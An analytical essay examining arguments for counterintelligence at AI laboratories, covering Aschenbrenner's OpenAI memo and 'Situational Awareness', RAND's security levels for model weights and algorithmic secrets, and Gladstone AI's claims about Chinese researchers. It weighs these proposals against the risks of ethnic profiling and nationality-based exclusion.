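# The Case for Counterintelligence at AI Laboratories, and What It Says About Chinese Researchers

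## Aschenbrenner's OpenAI memo and "Situational Awareness", 2023 to 2024

Counterintelligence at an AI laboratory means finding and stopping foreign spying through vetting, monitoring, limits on access and investigation. Since 2024, several writers have argued that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading companies do far too little of it, and that China is the main danger. Some want protection close to what the United States gives its military secrets. China produces a large share of the world's AI researchers, and some of them work in American laboratories. Anyone trying to stop Chinese spying in those laboratories has to decide whom to suspect and on what grounds.

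### What a spy could take, and whom to suspect

Training an AI model means adjusting a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, which the company stores as files. Training takes a great deal of money and computing power ("compute"), but copying the files takes almost none. Anyone with a copy and the necessary chips can run the model.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper to train. A rival who steals them can build its own models with less compute and without repeating the failed experiments that led to the methods, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model. An employee can also memorize a method and leave with it, which nobody can do with weights. This makes the insider threat especially hard to guard against, since someone with legitimate access may steal or leak methods willingly, under coercion or through carelessness.

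Three tests for deciding whom to suspect are easily confused. Ethnic profiling treats people as suspects because of their ancestry, so an engineer born in Ohio to Chinese parents falls under suspicion whatever her citizenship or conduct. A nationality rule is based on citizenship, so it might bar a Chinese citizen from a role but not the engineer from Ohio. An assessment of individual ties is based on a person's own exposure to pressure, such as parents or property in Shanghai. It could clear the Chinese citizen and flag an American of Irish descent who has a factory in Shenzhen. Most people with close relatives in China are of Chinese descent, so even a fair assessment of ties will affect that group more. Unlike ethnic profiling, though, it raises specific concerns that each person can answer.

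### The memo and the firing

Leopold Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, graduated from Columbia University at 19 and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Nearly everything publicly known about his security memo comes from his own account in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

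By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, there was what he calls a major security incident, which he did not describe, and he then sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed management about security, and management was unhappy with him. Human resources (HR) gave him an official warning for going to the board. He says the HR person told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was racist and unconstructive.

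OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for what it said was a leak. Aschenbrenner says he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything a human brain can do. He had shared it with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He didn't think this was secret because the superalignment team had already announced a four-year horizon. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming in its investigation and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways it disliked. He says the company told him outright that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

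OpenAI at first gave no comment to the newsletter Transformer for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. It responded in July in a New York Times report, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Liz Bourgeois, a spokeswoman, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation." She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his descriptions of its security.

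The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI held against him a warning he got for taking the memo to the board. The company could believe it had punished him for going to the board, not for raising the concern, and so deny in good faith that the concern cost him his job. Bourgeois's published statement contains nothing about the HR warning or the word "racist".

The same report revealed a breach at OpenAI. Early in 2023 a hacker entered the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and informed the board, but they did not tell the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. In their view the breach did not endanger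 the country either, since the hacker seemed to be a private person without links to any foreign state, and the company did not inform the FBI.

The Times's claim that Aschenbrenner alluded to this breach in the interview is doubtful. OpenAI says it dealt with the breach before he joined, but the incident he describes came a few weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. If both statements are accurate, there were two incidents. Patel later added a footnote to the transcript saying that an earlier link there had pointed to the wrong event, but he did not name the right one.

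The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is Aschenbrenner's best-known defender against the charge of racism. In *OpenAI #8* (2024), he called both of HR's labels "totally absurd", said that neither made sense in context, and read the firing as retaliation against a whistleblower. He also warned readers that they had only Aschenbrenner's side. This limits Mowshowitz's own verdict too, because Aschenbrenner supplied the context he relied on.

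If the story is accurate as told, it supports Mowshowitz. The CCP is a political party that runs a state with large intelligence services, and worrying about its spies implies nothing about anyone's ancestry. But nobody has published the memo, so outsiders cannot tell whether Aschenbrenner wrote only about the Chinese state or also proposed something about Chinese colleagues. They also don't know the HR person's exact words or what those words were a reply to. The HR person may have mistaken a security warning for prejudice, or may have objected to a particular sentence about Chinese staff. Both fit what is public. The episode is decent evidence that someone at OpenAI brought up racism when an employee brought up Chinese spying, but it cannot show who was right.

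Speaking to the Times about foreign staff, OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said, "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," and acknowledged that this carried risks the company had to work out. The reporters noted that federal and California law bar OpenAI from rejecting people because of their nationality. They also cited figures indicating that China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Knight was not asking for a blanket nationality rule, which OpenAI could not lawfully have adopted on its own in 2024.

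### The argument of "Lock Down the Labs"

Two months after he was fired, Aschenbrenner made his case publicly in *Situational Awareness*, a self-published 165-page essay released on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter 2024). Trent Kannegieter, who reviewed it for the legal site Lawfare, thought its claims about how soon AGI would arrive rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Fortune later reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, and quoted an AI governance expert who said its ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. The chapter on security is titled "Lock Down the Labs".

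Aschenbrenner granted that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would not help China much. Mowshowitz disagreed, and thought those weights would be highly useful for training and research. Aschenbrenner thought weights would become worth stealing once a model approached AGI, which he considered plausible by 2027. He thought algorithmic secrets mattered years earlier, because the laboratories were already working out the methods that would produce such a model. He expected developers to run short of internet text to train on, a limit he called the "data wall", and to get past it with new techniques such as letting models learn by trial and error. Until a couple of years before, companies had published their advances, and Chinese developers could read them. The leading companies had since stopped publishing, and he argued that if they could also stop the leaks, American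 laboratories would pull years ahead.

Aschenbrenner says weight security cannot wait either, though for a different reason. It needs new hardware and differently designed data centers, which take years to build, so a company that starts when the dangerous model is nearly ready will be too late.

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do the work of an AI researcher. Whoever holds its weights can run many copies and set them to improving AI, producing better systems that do the same work faster still. He calls this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". A country far behind could steal the weights at that point, start its own intelligence explosion, and erase the American lead. It would have to steal them at roughly the right time and have enough compute to run the copies. Aschenbrenner thinks China could supply that compute because it builds power plants so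 quickly.

He then connects security to safety, which broadens his case's appeal beyond people who want the United States to win. He argues that a developer with a lead of one or two years could take an extra six months to check that a new system was under control, but that a rival would overtake a developer that tried this with a lead of only one or two months. On this view, a person who cares mainly about AI accidents should also want locked-down laboratories. The conclusion depends on what he thinks the two governments would do with a lead. His chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* treats AI development as a contest in which the survival of the free world is at stake, a race framing that others dispute. The conclusion also depends on the leader using its extra time for safety. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, Mowshowitz agreed that the laboratories needed locking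 down but doubted the safety argument, because extra time at the end helps only if the problem is hard enough to need it and easy enough to solve with it.

He thinks good private security, of the kind hedge funds practice, could hold off ordinary economic espionage, but probably not a state that made AI its first priority. He points to trading firms that keep their edge for years even though their staff could give away the whole business in an hour's conversation. For the harder case, he cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China would probably still get the weights even if a private company ran a crash security program, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below ten percent. The government can subject staff to intense vetting, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the National Security Agency. In *The Project*, a later chapter, he predicts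 that the government will end up in charge of AGI development one way or another.

The United States government's own security record is the obvious difficulty for Aschenbrenner's argument. He partly acknowledges this, since his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from that government.

Aschenbrenner gives strong evidence, with many examples, that intelligence services are skilled in general, but his evidence that secrets were leaking from the laboratories is thinner. He reports that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, that researchers talked at parties in San Francisco, and that passers-by could read things through office windows. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on a Google paper to offer them jobs. He quotes the investor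 Marc Andreessen as saying that China was downloading all American AI research nightly, which Andreessen himself called an assumption. The one documented theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of copying AI code into a notes application and exporting it as PDF files. This evidence shows that stealing would have been easy, but not how much anyone had stolen.

### The arithmetic, and the price of security

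Aschenbrenner measures the value of the secrets in compute. He estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. A developer with a year's worth of secrets can therefore do with one chip what a rival without them does with about three. These gains multiply, so two years of secrets are equivalent to 10 times the compute and four years to 100 times. This is the basis for his claim that well-kept secrets could equal a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He compares this with American export controls on chips, which he guesses raise the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories about threefold, so by his estimates a single year of leaked methods would cancel the effect of the controls.

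*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which makes the stakes look larger. At that rate, two years of secrets are worth a 36-fold increase in compute, and a lead grows to tenfold in about 15 months, compared with two years under Aschenbrenner's figure.

Both rates measure all progress, but secrecy is valuable only for the part a rival cannot discover alone. If Chinese researchers rediscover half of each year's gain, counted in orders of magnitude, Aschenbrenner's two-year advantage shrinks from 10 times to about 3, and an advantage of 10 times takes four years to build. Faster progress also makes stolen methods outdated sooner. If methods improve sixfold a year, a thief who steals once is a factor of six behind again twelve months later, unless the thief keeps pace by other means. A spy who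 stays inside is therefore worth much more than one successful break-in, which is a reason to worry about insiders in particular.

Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on rediscovery. Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, Patel said, and if the next method is as simple as "some sort of self-play", a rival will find it without stealing it. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic idea spreads quickly but many details have to be right, and that China would manage to acquire the underlying large-scale engineering skill. Patel asked why Chinese engineers could work out the engineering and not the method. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner said, and cited the German atomic bomb project. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could serve in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist got the measurement wrong and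 had nothing to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Secrecy worked in this example, but its success depended on the rival making a mistake. Patel and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about whether Chinese laboratories would make a comparable one, and neither had evidence to settle it.

Aschenbrenner proposes severe measures. Data centers would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in sealed rooms built for classified material, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran. Staff would go through "extreme personnel vetting" and security clearances, with regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave and strict compartmentalization, so that each person knows only what the work requires. He defers on these specifications to the research organization RAND, which has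 defined levels of protection for model weights. He also offers a milder version for the near term, in which the company would vet and closely watch only the people who need the key details of a given breakthrough, perhaps dozens at a laboratory.

Many in the industry objected that this would slow research. Aschenbrenner answers that a company that accepts a 10% slowdown alone will lose to its competitors, but that the country benefits if every company accepts it. He argues that working at 90% speed and keeping the secrets is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen. He adds that the government will eventually impose a crackdown, and that starting gradually would hurt less.

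Aschenbrenner's comparison is right at the extremes he picked. Progressing 10% more slowly means having about 8 times the compute after two years instead of 10, a small loss if the alternative is no lead at all. But real security stops only some leaks. If half of all advances leak, measures that slow progress by 10% increase the lead only if they cut leakage below about 44%. If only a tenth leak, even perfect security gains nothing at that slowdown. The case therefore depends on how much was leaking, which he could not document. His 10% also counts only friction, not the loss of researchers who would quit or never join because of the vetting.

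Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the CCP within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, and that the damage would be irreversible. Even with a deadline, this bold forecast is hard to score because a competent thief leaves no public trace. A Chinese laboratory that catches up may have stolen the method, hired someone who knew it, or developed it independently.

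### What he says about Chinese researchers

In "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner never discusses ethnicity or discrimination. He mentions one Chinese individual, Ding, whom he calls "a Chinese national". He focuses on the CCP and its security ministry, and also names Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats. The chapter neither calls for ethnic profiling nor rules it out. He asks for extreme vetting but does not say what the vetters should look for or ignore.

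One of his measures, security clearances, would in effect select people by nationality, whatever he intended. The United States ordinarily grants clearances only to its own citizens, so a laboratory that required one of every researcher would exclude Germans and Indians along with Chinese citizens.

Aschenbrenner had more room to discuss Chinese researchers in his four and a half hours with Patel, and an obvious occasion, since he brought up the charge of racism himself. He conceded that he had not been at his most diplomatic and moved on. He also said that Chinese intelligence threatens people's families to get cooperation, and when Patel worried about friends in the laboratories, he agreed that their families were at risk. This treats researchers as possible victims because of their individual ties, but he did not discuss how a company should treat an employee whose parents live within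 reach of the Chinese police. When Patel asked whether Westernized researchers in China would really build superintelligence for Xi Jinping, he answered that they would not be the ones in charge. He passed on a rumor that China no longer lets its most senior AI researchers travel, but said nothing about Chinese and Chinese-American staff in American laboratories.

Two of his asides about Covid may explain the gap. He recalled that in early 2020 some people dismissed alarm about the virus as racism, shortly before it overwhelmed them. He seems to have seen the HR warning as a similar refusal to face a real danger. The comparison is fair in that the virus was dangerous, but it leaves out the abuse that Asian Americans faced because of it. A person can take Chinese espionage seriously and still ask who will be harmed by efforts to stop it.

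Others who work on Chinese espionage have said this outright. Anna Puglisi's research gave rise to the term "nontraditional collector" for people who gather technology without being professional spies. At a meeting recorded in the National Academies' *The Nature of the Geopolitical Challenge*, she said that open democracies have no room for xenophobia or ethnic profiling. She also argued for principled protection against the Chinese state, and said that closing the doors would only benefit China.

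Aschenbrenner is an immigrant himself and shows no hostility to immigrants. He called it "incredibly tragic" that the green card backlog had nearly kept Patel, who was born in India, from starting his podcast. But Aschenbrenner never connects immigration with security. Mowshowitz, who shares his alarm about the laboratories, thought this was a serious omission. He argued that many gifted Chinese researchers may not want the CCP to win, and that the United States could be recruiting them while it still can.

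## RAND's security levels for weights and for research, 2024 to 2026

Aschenbrenner left the details of how to lock down a laboratory to RAND, which had published its plan the month before his essay. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what a company would have to do to protect its weights from thieves with different capabilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends that scheme to algorithmic secrets, or "algorithmic insights". Neither report estimates how much anyone has stolen, so the gap in Aschenbrenner's evidence remains, but they do describe what protection would mean for the people who work in a laboratory, including those from China.

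### How RAND graded the attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the first report (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, six held national security jobs in government, and only two specialized in insider threats. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and grouped them into nine categories, from software flaws and stolen passwords to break-ins, tampering with suppliers and recruiting employees. It included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that remain secret.

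RAND also defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity", from OC1, a lone amateur, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method was for each class against an average technology company with basic protection. RAND then assigned each defense to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the method that defense guards against, though it adjusted the results after further consultation.

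These scores are less certain than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought the level 3 defenses would stop everyone, and others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. So the experts agreed least about the levels that matter most for an argument about China. RAND has a fair reason for relying on opinion, since a count of known cases would miss the best state operations, which stay hidden, but outsiders can't check the secret cases.

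RAND confined the first report to weights partly because they are useful to a thief. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, whereas RAND estimated that the computing to run a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than anything else a laboratory has. They take up terabytes, a company can keep them on a few central servers, and most people who work with a model never need to read them directly. A model's design takes up far less space, and many more engineers have to know it.

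A cap on how much data can leave the servers protects a model's weights much better than it protects research. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to copy a one-terabyte model and 28 years to copy a tenth of it, but less than a minute to copy a page of text explaining how to train the model.

### What each level means for staff

The table pairs RAND's security levels for weights (SL1 to SL5) with the insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

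| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main staff measures for weights | Main staff measures for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1: one amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees | Nondisclosure agreements that cover secret methods |
| 2 | OC2: one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Regular training, mock phishing emails, access for relevant teams only | Sharing on a need-to-know basis, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
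| 3 | OC3: ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Background checks on everyone, repeat screening, limits on how many people have access | Formal compartments, screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behavior |
| 4 | OC4: 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Occasional integrity tests, a stronger insider-threat program | Surveillance for insider risk, reporting of relationships, approval of foreign travel |
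| 5 | OC5: 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's capabilities | Supervised access for everyone, personal protection for key staff | Security clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly housing on site |

Controls on employees tighten sharply at security level 3 (SL3). RAND considered insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, but SL2 has no defense designed for them. At SL3, the company checks the background of every employee and, every six months, screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Everyone else uses the model through software that makes copying hard. Some of the experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people or fewer, while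 others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 in 2024. It would require eight independent layers of security, and the weights would have to be kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Protecting those copies to the same standard would require hardware that nobody had yet developed. RAND thought companies would probably need help from the national security agencies.

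Neither report grades a named laboratory, and the newest evidence on where the industry stands is limited. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought it likely that many AI developers had already taken the ISL1 and ISL2 measures or "should be interested in doing so", a description that could include companies that had done nothing. On a generous reading, many developers are at about level 2 for their secrets, which should stop an opportunistic hacker but isn't meant to stop a disloyal employee, let alone a state. They think ISL3 is achievable within an ordinary company, since defense contractors already work similarly, but they don't say that any laboratory has achieved it.

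### Why secrets are harder to protect

RAND didn't design SL1 to SL5 for thefts like the 2023 breach at OpenAI, in which the hacker took technical details without reaching the models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 to adapt the scheme. Ten experts attended and ten contributed separately. The team also interviewed eight experts individually. Three participants specialized in human intelligence (spying through people) and one in AI research. The new list has 44 methods of theft. The six additions include surveillance of offices, former employees who take knowledge with them, and conversations in which someone draws out a secret without the speaker noticing.

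Participants rated human intelligence and other non-technical risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the amateurs in OC1. The methods they thought open to amateurs rely mainly on mistakes by the company or its staff, such as an exposed password or a former employee who says too much, rather than on agents inside the laboratory. Training and tidier procedures would prevent many of these mistakes without anyone having to judge who is loyal.

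The main defense is compartmentalization. At ISL2, managers informally limit sensitive results to the teams that need them. ISL3 adds formal compartments with code names and access lists, and ISL4 adds separate encryption keys, so that breaking into one compartment doesn't open the others. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one. A foreign agent who got a job at the laboratory could then steal only part of its secrets. But compartments make it harder for AI researchers to combine ideas from several areas, which they often need to do. AI tools can also bypass the compartments. For example, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show an engineer methods from a compartment she isn't allowed into, which background checks wouldn't catch.

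A laboratory might hold its weights at SL4 and its secrets at ISL2, a combination that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call reasonable for a company that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights. Suppose one of its researchers designs training methods and has parents in Shanghai. Because SL4 includes everything in SL3, the company has checked her background. If she works on sensitive systems, it also screens her again every six months and may test her integrity. She can't copy the weights or take a phone near the machines that store them.

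The researcher's ideas are much less protected than the weights. Her manager limits who sees her results, and she has had security training and signed a nondisclosure agreement. ISL2 doesn't require her to get approval before visiting her parents or to report her relationships. If she resigns, the company cuts off her access, takes back her laptop and reminds her of her obligations. The company is prepared for a routine state operation against the weights, but a state could get the method by bribing one researcher.

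That may be the right choice for a company that mainly fears someone misusing a dangerous model. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning it is backwards, because he thinks research secrets matter years before weights do. Which view is right depends largely on how soon a rival would find the method without stealing it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this the method's "shelf life". They say it can range from weeks to years, and leave each company to estimate it for its own methods.

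### What the upper levels cost

If the company raised protection of the secrets to ISL4, the researcher could work only from approved fixed locations and would need permission to travel abroad, particularly to places the company considers high-risk. Reviewers would check her papers and some of her online posts before she published them. A security team would combine records of her movements, meetings and messages, including the content of the messages, and look for anything unusual. Guards might search her bag when she left. Under ISL5, she could not discuss the work outside approved rooms, even with a colleague, and might have to live on or next to the site.

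Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these measures would fundamentally change how a laboratory operates, and that some may be impossible without government help. Secure buildings and a supply of cleared staff take years to prepare, so they advise companies that might need them to start planning early. Their experts generally agreed that the costs were high and the threat real, but disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the costs. The report does not estimate how many people would quit or how much the upper levels would slow research, so Aschenbrenner's figure of a 10% slowdown is still a guess.

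### Nationality and ethnicity

The main chapters of the two reports and the detailed list of staff measures for ISL1 to ISL5 don't discuss ethnicity, discrimination or civil liberties. A footnote in the 2024 report's introduction cites an executive order on racial equity, but only to support a sentence about national security. The reports do mention nationality in their examples of spying and in one rule at ISL5.

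RAND describes operations by American, Russian, Cuban and Chinese intelligence, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add an Australian one, the bugging of East Timor's cabinet room. RAND defines "candidate placement" as a state training someone in advance to win a sensitive job. Its examples are two Soviet spies, Kim Philby and Marcus Klingberg, and Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola. Jin is a poor fit because RAND reports only that she was accused of sending confidential material to China, which an employee can do without having been planted. Treating such a case as placement makes an ordinary Chinese job applicant look more suspicious than the evidence warrants.

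RAND's scheme gives a company little reason to judge people by origin. It defines attackers by their money, time, skills and access, so a disloyal insider is in OC3 wherever he was born. Most of the SL3 defenses, such as limits on copying or a rule that two people must approve a change to sensitive code, restrain everyone, so the company doesn't have to guess who the spy is. This is the strongest answer in either report to the fear that counterintelligence must mean suspecting Chinese staff.

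Output limits protect algorithmic secrets less well than weights, because employees can carry the secrets in their memory. ISL4 therefore requires employees with the most sensitive knowledge to report every relationship that could expose them to pressure, and the security team watches for travel to high-risk places. RAND had already noted that states threaten relatives to gain cooperation, and cited a Freedom House study of China's coercion of exiles. The concern is therefore legitimate, and a company could use what it learns to protect people. But if the company counts China as high-risk, a researcher who visits her parents there every year will attract attention, and the ISL4 measures give her no way to see or challenge the security team's conclusions.

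Government-standard vetting does restrict staff by nationality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues associate it with ISL4 or ISL5 in their summary, but include it only at ISL5 in their detailed list. There they limit access to people cleared by a single country, "e.g., cleared U.S. persons", and rule out routine sharing with "foreign-national staff". The heading also allows "an equivalent verification process", but the restriction on foreign staff still applies. Like the clearances Aschenbrenner proposed, this rule is based on nationality, not ethnicity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't list the loss of foreign researchers among the drawbacks of ISL5, although it could be the largest one for a laboratory that recruits worldwide.

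The rule would also miss some spies. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide which country he works for and invent a cause to suit the employee, so an American who wants AI companies to be more open might help a foreign service without knowing it. Two of RAND's examples are Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI and said he did it for money, and Ana Montes, whom Cuba recruited because she opposed American policy in Central America. Both worked for agencies that require security clearances, and Montes spied for well over a decade before she was caught.

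## Gladstone AI's claims about Chinese researchers, and their use in Congress, 2024 to 2026

RAND graded attackers by their resources and said little about where a laboratory's employees come from. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, wrote in 2025 that Chinese intelligence singles out people of Chinese ethnicity, including some American citizens. In 2026, two senators repeated the claim in letters to nine AI companies.

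### The two Gladstone reports

The State Department commissioned Gladstone's first report in November 2022, when the firm had four people and was about a year old, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The team interviewed more than 200 people about the dangers of advanced AI and published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024. The team also passed on statements from whistleblowers at leading laboratories, which *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) later summarized. The whistleblowers said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some laboratories were shutting down researchers who asked for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

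The statement about weights is the most serious of these because it alleges actual thefts, whereas most of Aschenbrenner's evidence showed only that theft would be easy. But the summary names no laboratory, model or date, so outsiders can't check it. The joke shows that the researcher suspected spying, not that anyone at the laboratory had found any.

The 2025 report is a plan for a government-backed project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every task. Harris and Harris spent a year on it and interviewed over 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, laboratory staff and constitutional lawyers. Most are anonymous. The published version has many redactions, and Harris and Harris randomized their lengths so that readers can't guess how much text is missing.

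Some of the Gladstone AI team's best evidence of poor security is their own experience. They say they were receiving updates on secret training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no right to the information. A former OpenAI researcher also told them about two security flaws. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said that security staff and management knew about both flaws but did not address them for months. If he was right, OpenAI's weights were badly exposed to every employee, regardless of national origin.

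### What the report says about Chinese staff

The section on personnel opens with the claim that China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its main civilian intelligence agency, "targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of highest-level national policy". Harris and Harris say the ministry pressures people through relatives, money and other ties to China. It usually starts small, by cutting off a relative's healthcare or blocking a relative's promotion, but it can escalate to seizing property, imprisoning relatives or making them disappear, and intimidating the person in the United States. They say China does this to its own citizens and to ethnic Chinese abroad, including some US citizens, "particularly if they have family or financial ties to the Chinese mainland."

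Gladstone AI concedes in a footnote that public sources have tended to stress nationality, not ethnicity. For the claim about ethnicity, it relies on "several former defense and intelligence officers", all unnamed, who were "very clear" about it. It adds that the claim is consistent with recent statements by Xi Jinping, and links to a news article about his call for ethnic Chinese to tell Beijing's story. That call is weak support, since a government can ask a diaspora for good publicity without having a policy of recruiting spies from it. The officers may well be right, and people who did this work would know things the public doesn't. But the main text states the claim as fact, though it rests mainly on the word of a few people whom readers can't identify or question.

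A former senior national security executive tells one of the few concrete stories in the section. When a power cut took most of the Berkeley campus offline, the Chinese students in one dormitory panicked. They were supposed to check in online at set times, and feared that if they missed a check-in, a mother's insulin might not arrive or a brother might not get permission to travel. The dormitory's resident adviser told a counterintelligence team, and the executive concluded that China controls "their operatives" very closely.

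The authors heard the story at third hand or worse. Even if every detail is true, it describes frightened students whom a government was watching, and nothing in it suggests that any of them had collected information for China, but the executive calls them operatives. Investigators at a laboratory who made the same assumption would treat victims of coercion as suspects.

Harris and Harris say Chinese researchers have been "invaluable to American tech for generations" and will keep helping the United States compete. A senior researcher told them that well over half of the researchers at the leading laboratories were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris want to keep foreign talent, and they propose "aggressively expanding" Limited Access Authorization, a program that helps US national laboratories employ foreigners. This makes their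 plan more open to foreign researchers than RAND's highest level for algorithmic secrets, which admits only people cleared by a single country.

Their vetting would be intense. Investigators would ask where a person's family lives, go through a detailed travel history and cross-check the answers. The project would continuously monitor staff and their communications, and might inspect personal phones and laptops. Gladstone AI calls some of this "privacy-violating" but says it is normal for a project expected to produce weapons of mass destruction. It thinks the ordinary process for a Top Secret clearance is too slow and ignores useful sources, such as advertising data, the dark web and records in foreign languages. It argues that private firms could do better, and that an executive order could let laboratories hire and dismiss people based on these checks.

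Gladstone AI says the order should do this "to avoid wrongful termination lawsuits". But a lawsuit is one of the few ways an employee could show that investigators had confused her with someone else or counted her ancestry against her. The proposal would remove that protection without adding a right to appeal. Gladstone AI also mentions executive powers that could help deal with researchers who fail the checks, but it redacts the details and offers briefings in person. The public therefore can't judge what would happen to those researchers.

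The unredacted text doesn't discuss discrimination or ethnic profiling. The closest it comes is a remark that efforts against insider threats will face "constitutional roadblocks". It doesn't specify which constitutional protections this means, and the phrase presents them only as an obstacle.

### From targeting to exclusion

The ethnicity claim does not by itself justify keeping Chinese researchers out, though readers can easily take it that way. Three claims each need their own evidence: that China targets a group, that members of the group are working for China, and that a laboratory should exclude them.

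Harris and Harris offer no numbers, and the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory has 300 researchers of Chinese descent, the ministry approaches all of them, and 2% give in. The claim about targeting would be true, and the laboratory would have six spies. Excluding the whole group would remove those six along with 294 people who had refused to help.

An advocate of exclusion could fairly answer that even six spies could do serious harm. Researchers told Gladstone AI that some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. These stakes justify strong precautions even if betrayal is rare. But they justify excluding Chinese researchers only if milder measures would not catch the six, and if the ministry would not then recruit other people, for example by paying American engineers.

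Gladstone AI's own account of how China applies pressure also implies that ethnicity is a poor test of who is vulnerable. The ministry can threaten someone's mother only if she, or something she depends on, is within its reach. An American engineer whose family left China three generations ago may be on the ministry's list and still have nothing it can threaten. If the ministry does choose its targets by ethnicity, a laboratory has good reason to warn people of Chinese descent and offer them confidential help. But to judge who is vulnerable, the laboratory still has to look at individual ties, which the proposed questions about family and travel would cover.

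Harris and Harris write that some of the most capable people at American firms "may" be compromised, and that this forces a trade-off between security and talent. They never propose excluding anyone for being Chinese, but a reader could draw that conclusion from the passage, and the section includes no warning against it.

### "Almost certainly CCP-penetrated"

In the report's summary, Harris and Harris write that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", and they add in a footnote that other powers have probably got in too. Later, they attribute nearly the same judgment to one former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence. They then advise readers to assume that the Chinese government knows all the American laboratories' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its leading companies, though they admit that they have no specific information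 about which companies.

The authors don't define "penetrated", which could mean that China has one informant on a product team or that it can read everything. The first is quite plausible for a large company with foreign offices, loose security and a determined adversary. The second would require spies to get past whatever internal limits exist at every laboratory and to keep up as methods change, so evidence of an informant does little to establish it.

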